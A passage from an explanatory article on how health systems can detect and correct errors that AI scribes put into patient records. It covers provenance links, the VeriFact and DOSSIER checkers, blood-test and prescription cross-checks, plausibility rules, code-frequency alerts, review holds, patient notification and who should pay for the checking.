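A code can also carry a link to the passage that justifies it. Anima's software shows staff a quotation beside each suggested code, but a later system can use the quotation only if it is sent with the code. Sam Schifman, a software engineer who works on the HL7 guide, told Health Samurai's meeting that such links belong in the Provenance resource, because attaching them to the diagnosis would add data that many recipients don't need.

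The receiving software could then compare the two. It would find that Carol's code for definite diabetes came from the words "it could be diabetes". In their hospital experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the model that checked claims an instruction that also suits this comparison: "Certainty is part of the claim." The model had to mark a claim as contradicted if it stated as fact something the source only raised as a possibility. If a claim was plausible but the source never mentioned it, the model had to mark it as "not addressed" rather than supported.

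The linked passage has to be long enough to show what the clinician finally decided. In the thumb spica consultation, the clinician's first mention of the splint would support "thumb spica applied", and only the words that follow show that the clinician changed the plan. The link should also store the passage's text, since some scribes delete their recordings after 30 days.

### Checking a note against older notes

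*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes software that checks a text about a patient against the rest of the patient's record. The software splits the text into single statements and turns the older notes into a searchable store of facts. For each statement, it retrieves up to 50 related facts, and a language model then labels the statement supported, not supported or not addressed. In one example, an AI summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason doctors had put a patient on a ventilator. According to the nursing notes, the ventilator was for a procedure, and VeriFact marked the statement as not supported.

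The team tested VeriFact on hospital summaries for 100 patients, and three clinicians labelled each statement. In the published version, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' combined verdict on 93.2% of statements, while the clinicians agreed with one another on at most 88.5%, according to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026).

This comparison makes the software look better than it is. A majority verdict reduces the effect of individual mistakes, so a careful reader should agree with it more often than with any one colleague. The 88.5% also comes from short, single-fact statements in AI-written summaries. VeriFact scored 88.8% on those statements in the preprint, and its best result, 92.7%, came from whole sentences.

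It is most important for a consuming system to catch unsupported statements, but even the clinicians often disagreed about which ones those were. When at least one clinician marked a short statement from an AI summary as not supported, the clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. Most statements in the AI summaries were supported, so a checker could score well overall while judging the few unsupported ones poorly.

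The records also came from one hospital between 2001 and 2012 (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*), so the test doesn't show how VeriFact would perform on a record that already contains a scribe's mistakes.

New diagnoses are harder to check. Carol's older notes don't mention diabetes, so VeriFact should label the diagnosis "not addressed", but it would do the same for a patient whose diabetes was real and new. It would be more useful for Walter, since only one of his ten notes for the year mentions diabetes, though its absence from the other nine is weak evidence against the diagnosis. VeriFact also can't detect omissions, a weakness it shares with ordinary AI judges.

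#### Why a false source passes

A checker that compares a summary only with its source can't detect that a test letter was filed under the wrong patient, which is one possible explanation of the London case. The checker would receive the same text if the letter did belong to that patient, so it must give the same answer either way. A better model can't solve this, because the information needed to tell the difference is in neither the summary nor the source.

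Adding the rest of the record to a check helps only if the error hasn't already spread there. VeriFact treats the record as true, and it can still retrieve an old mistake after a clinician has corrected it in a newer note. The emergency physician John Lee, in his April 2026 workshop slides *AI in Clinical Practice*, calls it "laundered history" when an AI tool reads an earlier tool's error and treats it as confirmed. The best time to run the check is before the draft enters the record, because afterwards a false note can be used as evidence for its own claims.

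### Evidence from outside the note

Laboratory results and dispensed prescriptions usually enter the record separately from the scribe's note. A scribe normally can't add a result to the laboratory's database.

*DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses such data to check claims by turning them into database queries. To check "patient was given a vasodilator", the system searches the table of medicines, finds nitroprusside, and uses a medical knowledge base to establish that it is a vasodilator.

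A check on diabetes codes can be simpler. The software would look for an HbA1c of 6.5% or more, the usual threshold for diagnosis, or a prescription for a diabetes drug. It should accept old results, because treatment can bring the level back below the threshold. Metformin alone is weaker evidence, since doctors also prescribe it for other conditions. This check would have held Carol's code until her blood test came back, and probably the London man's too. The check must count only medicines that someone prescribed or dispensed, because the false London summary included its own list of medicines and doses.

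To check D62, the code behind the disputed rise in anaemia after childbirth, the software could compare haemoglobin before and after the birth and look for iron treatment, a transfusion or repeat tests. Neither a low haemoglobin nor the absence of a transfusion would be enough on its own to show whether the code is correct.

Independent data can also be wrong or out of date. The blood analysers that read too high in 2024/25 led to diagnoses that a check against the same readings would have confirmed. Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who spoke at the same workshop as Lee, described a visit at which she and her patient decided to stop tacrolimus because of serious side effects. The scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus". Comparing the note with the prescription record would expose the mistake only if the prescription had already been cancelled. If it was still active, the outdated record would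 match the incorrect note.

The same check can run in reverse to find omissions. Software could search for patients who have two high HbA1c results but no diabetes code. Ruth's repeat inhaler prescriptions would point to the lung disease that her scribe left out. A clinician would still have to confirm the diagnosis, because people with asthma use some of the same inhalers.

### Values that cannot be right

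Plausibility rules take little computation and need no language model. A rule on body temperature would reject 13.7°C. A rule comparing a child's weight with earlier readings would have caught Alexander Reid's 145 kg, since his BMI had been normal two years before. A limit on repeated sentences would catch an AI note shown by Jodyn Platt, another speaker at Lee's workshop, in which a patient had no pain when lifting her leg to get on and off a scooter, a kayak, a yacht, a cruise ship and dozens of other things.

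These rules miss any error that produces a plausible value, such as the HbA1c that a scribe changed from 7.7% to 7.0%. They can also fail because of how they handle impossible values. The national vaccination system capped recent BMI readings at 47, which turned impossible readings into extreme but plausible ones, so those patients still counted as severely obese. Rejecting the reading and asking for a new measurement would be safer.

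### When one code suddenly becomes common

Software can also count how often each code appears and raise an alert when the count jumps after a new tool comes into use. The D62 rate at the hospital system that the Blue Cross plan audited rose about eightfold in two years, enough to trigger almost any such alert.

Smaller changes are hard to detect at a single practice. Suppose a practice normally adds 50 new diabetes codes a year, and a new scribe adds 20 false ones a year. The monthly count rises from about 4.2 to 5.8. Chance alone moves a count of 4.2 by about two in either direction (its square root), so the practice would notice nothing unusual. Across 100 such practices, the monthly total rises from 417 to 583, while chance accounts for only about 20. A vendor or national body could therefore detect the change within a month.

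An alert shows that something changed, but the cause may be good. Staff might be finding more real disease, as hospitals say they are with haemorrhage. Comparing practices that installed the tool with similar ones that hadn't would help show which explanation is right. The alert also misses errors that were there from the start. Counting how often staff delete a code soon after it is added can help find those, and Accurx first learned of its vaccination problem from such deletions.

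### How many real patients a blood-test check delays

The value of the blood-test check depends on how many codes are false. In an example with invented figures, a practice has 10,000 patients, 700 of whom already have diabetes and the correct code. Over a year, another 50 develop diabetes and receive a code, and 20 people without diabetes receive a false one. The check holds 90% of false codes. It also holds 10% of correct ones, for example because a hospital did the test and the result never reached the practice.

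| | New codes only | Every diabetes code |
|---|---|---|
| Real codes | 50 | 750 |
| False codes | 20 | 20 |
| False codes that the check holds | 18 | 18 |
| Real patients whom the check delays | 5 | 75 |
| Share of held codes that are false | 78% | 19% |

Only 2.6% of all the diabetes codes are false, but 29% of the new ones are. Checking every code catches the same 18 errors as checking only new codes, but delays 15 times as many patients who do have diabetes. The software should therefore run the check once, when a code first appears. Errors already in the records would need a separate clean-up.

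The share of held codes that are false also depends on how accurate the scribe is. If the scribe improved and produced only two false codes a year, the check would hold about two false codes and five real ones. Staff who had learned to trust the alerts would then find most of them wrong.

### A letter, a payment and a treatment prompt

Different systems should treat the same 23 held codes differently. For eye screening, suppose again that a needless letter does 1 unit of harm, a missed patient does 20, and a staff check counts as 0.5. Sending all 70 letters does 20 units of harm. Holding 23 and checking each comes to 11.5, and two needless letters still go out, for a total of 13.5. Holding is better as long as the delay harms each of the five real patients by less than 1.3 units. That seems likely if the delay is a couple of weeks, since the guidance allows three months for a first screening.

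If nobody resolves the holds, the five real patients get no letter and the harm rises to 102 units. Each hold therefore needs a deadline after which the letter goes out anyway. The staff time alone for checking every diabetes code would come to 46.5 units, more than all the needless letters combined.

The answer is different for payments. Suppose the same patients belonged to a Medicare Advantage plan, each code was worth $1,740 a year, as in Walter's case, and a staff check cost $30. Checking all 93 held codes would cost $2,790 and stop $31,320 in false payments. The plan would have to wait for the $130,500 it was owed for accurate codes, but it would get the money once it supplied test results. Medicare already recalculates its payments after the year has begun, so it could settle the difference then. The sensible default for payments is to withhold the extra amount until the evidence arrives,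 and to check old codes as well as new ones.

A statin prompt can usually wait too, because the score predicts risk over ten years and Carol's blood test takes days. The software could show her GP both scores, 12% with the diabetes code and 5% without it, with a note that no blood result supports the code. An allergy warning can't wait, because ignoring a real aspirin allergy could kill a patient within minutes, whereas heeding a false one could deprive them of a useful drug.

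| Automatic decision | If nothing supports the entry | If nobody resolves the question |
|---|---|---|
| Screening letter | Hold briefly and ask the practice | Send the letter |
| Risk-adjusted payment | Pay without the code | Keep withholding the extra amount |
| Statin prompt | Show the score with and without the code | Leave the choice to the GP and patient |
| Allergy warning | Warn at once and show the source | Keep warning |

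### Holding a decision for a person

Some evidence suggests that people who review held decisions often change them. In WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states, AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The reviewers approved more than half of the requests the AI had not. These figures don't show that the reviewers were right, and the pilot concerns coverage rather than errors in notes. The pilot also shows that waiting can cause problems, since late decisions were among the reasons Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors in the first three months.

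Review works less well when the reviewer has only seconds. In slides, Lee contrasts the promise of a human in the loop with a "physician reviewing in 5 seconds, managing 5 other things". When a system holds a decision for review, it should show the reviewer a narrow question and identify the missing evidence: "This patient has a new diabetes code but no HbA1c on file. Is the diagnosis right?" Showing only the signed note would invite the reviewer to approve the mistake again.

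The organisation should record how often reviewers change a decision. If they release 99% of holds, either the check that triggers the holds is poor or the reviewers are not looking closely. Planting a few known errors among the holds would show which is true.

### Telling the patient

Platt also reported a survey in which 95.2% of people wanted to know when AI was used in their healthcare. But a notice that "AI helped to write your record" gives the patient nothing to check. It would be more useful to tell Carol that her record now lists type 2 diabetes, that the practice will pass this to the eye screening service, and how to object if nobody has given her that diagnosis. The practice should send this message when the code enters her record, before other systems act on it.

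Patients can find mistakes that professionals miss. MDLinx's *'Please, please proofread your AI notes'* describes a physician assistant on medical leave who found several errors in AI-written notes of their own appointments. This is one anecdote, and the patient, like the healthcare professional in the Healthwatch stories, knew how to read a medical record. Other patients may need plain wording, a translation or a phone call to help them check their notes.

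Notifying patients of new diagnoses doesn't show them which diagnoses are missing from their records. A yearly list of recorded conditions, with the question "Is anything missing?", would give Ruth a chance to mention her lung disease. The list would be less effective against upcoding, since few patients know whether their blood loss met the criteria for D62.

### Sending a correction to every copy

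To correct every copy of an entry, a practice has to know where the copies went. Lee's slides trace one error from a scribe's note to the problem list, a disease registry and an analytics database. The practice could log each system that received the entry, send all of them the correction under the same identifier, and ask each to confirm it. Each recipient would then have to undo what it did with the entry, for example by cancelling a letter or recalculating a payment.

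A correction to a diagnosis code should include more than the word "deleted", or an AI tool may suggest the code again from an old summary. The next tool can find an entry such as "diabetes ruled out by blood test", with a date and a name.

Provenance makes it possible to correct many records at once. One purpose of the HL7 guide is to let organisations trace the affected data when a model or prompt turns out to be faulty. The mandatory label shows that AI influenced an entry, but tracing the entries a faulty model influenced also requires the optional Provenance resource, which identifies the model.

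Chains of AI tools make the source of an error harder to find. Carol's code passed through speech recognition, a scribe and perhaps a coding tool, and any of them could have introduced the error. The guide's editors said at Health Samurai's meeting that the guide doesn't address such chains. Sussdorff's team works around this by saving the transcript separately with its own provenance, so that each step leaves a record.

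### Who should pay

Setting up the software may be the easier part. Sussdorff said that connecting the guide to the German product took about an hour with an AI agent, followed by a day of implementation, although a national recall system or an old hospital network would take far longer. The checks would also take staff time every year. At ten minutes each, the 23 queries in the example would take a practice about four hours, and checking every diabetes code would take more than 15. That is manageable for one condition, but similar checks for 50 conditions would take up nearly all of one person's time for weeks.

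Alert fatigue limits the number of checks a practice can run sooner than money does. Clinicians who see many false alarms start to dismiss them all, including the true ones. Most of these queries don't need to interrupt a consultation, so the software could send them to an administrator in a weekly batch, and the practice could switch off any check that rarely finds an error. If no one were assigned to investigate a code-frequency alert, it would be a safeguard only in theory, like the "dashboards no one has staff to act on" that Lee lists.

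The practice does the checking, but others often benefit. In the Medicare Advantage example, the government would save $31,320, while a doctor's office would spend hours looking for test results. The payer should cover that work and pay the same fee whether the answer confirms the code or leads to its removal. For screening, the programme that wants an accurate list has the best reason to pay. When a batch of false entries can be traced through provenance data to one version of an AI scribe, the vendor should pay for the clean-up, and a hospital can write this into the contract before it buys.

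The American government expects its new rule to save $1.55 billion by reducing what software developers must do. Some of that work will move to hospitals. As Nonalgorithmic points out, developers of predictive tools now have no federal obligation to monitor how their tools perform after a hospital installs them.
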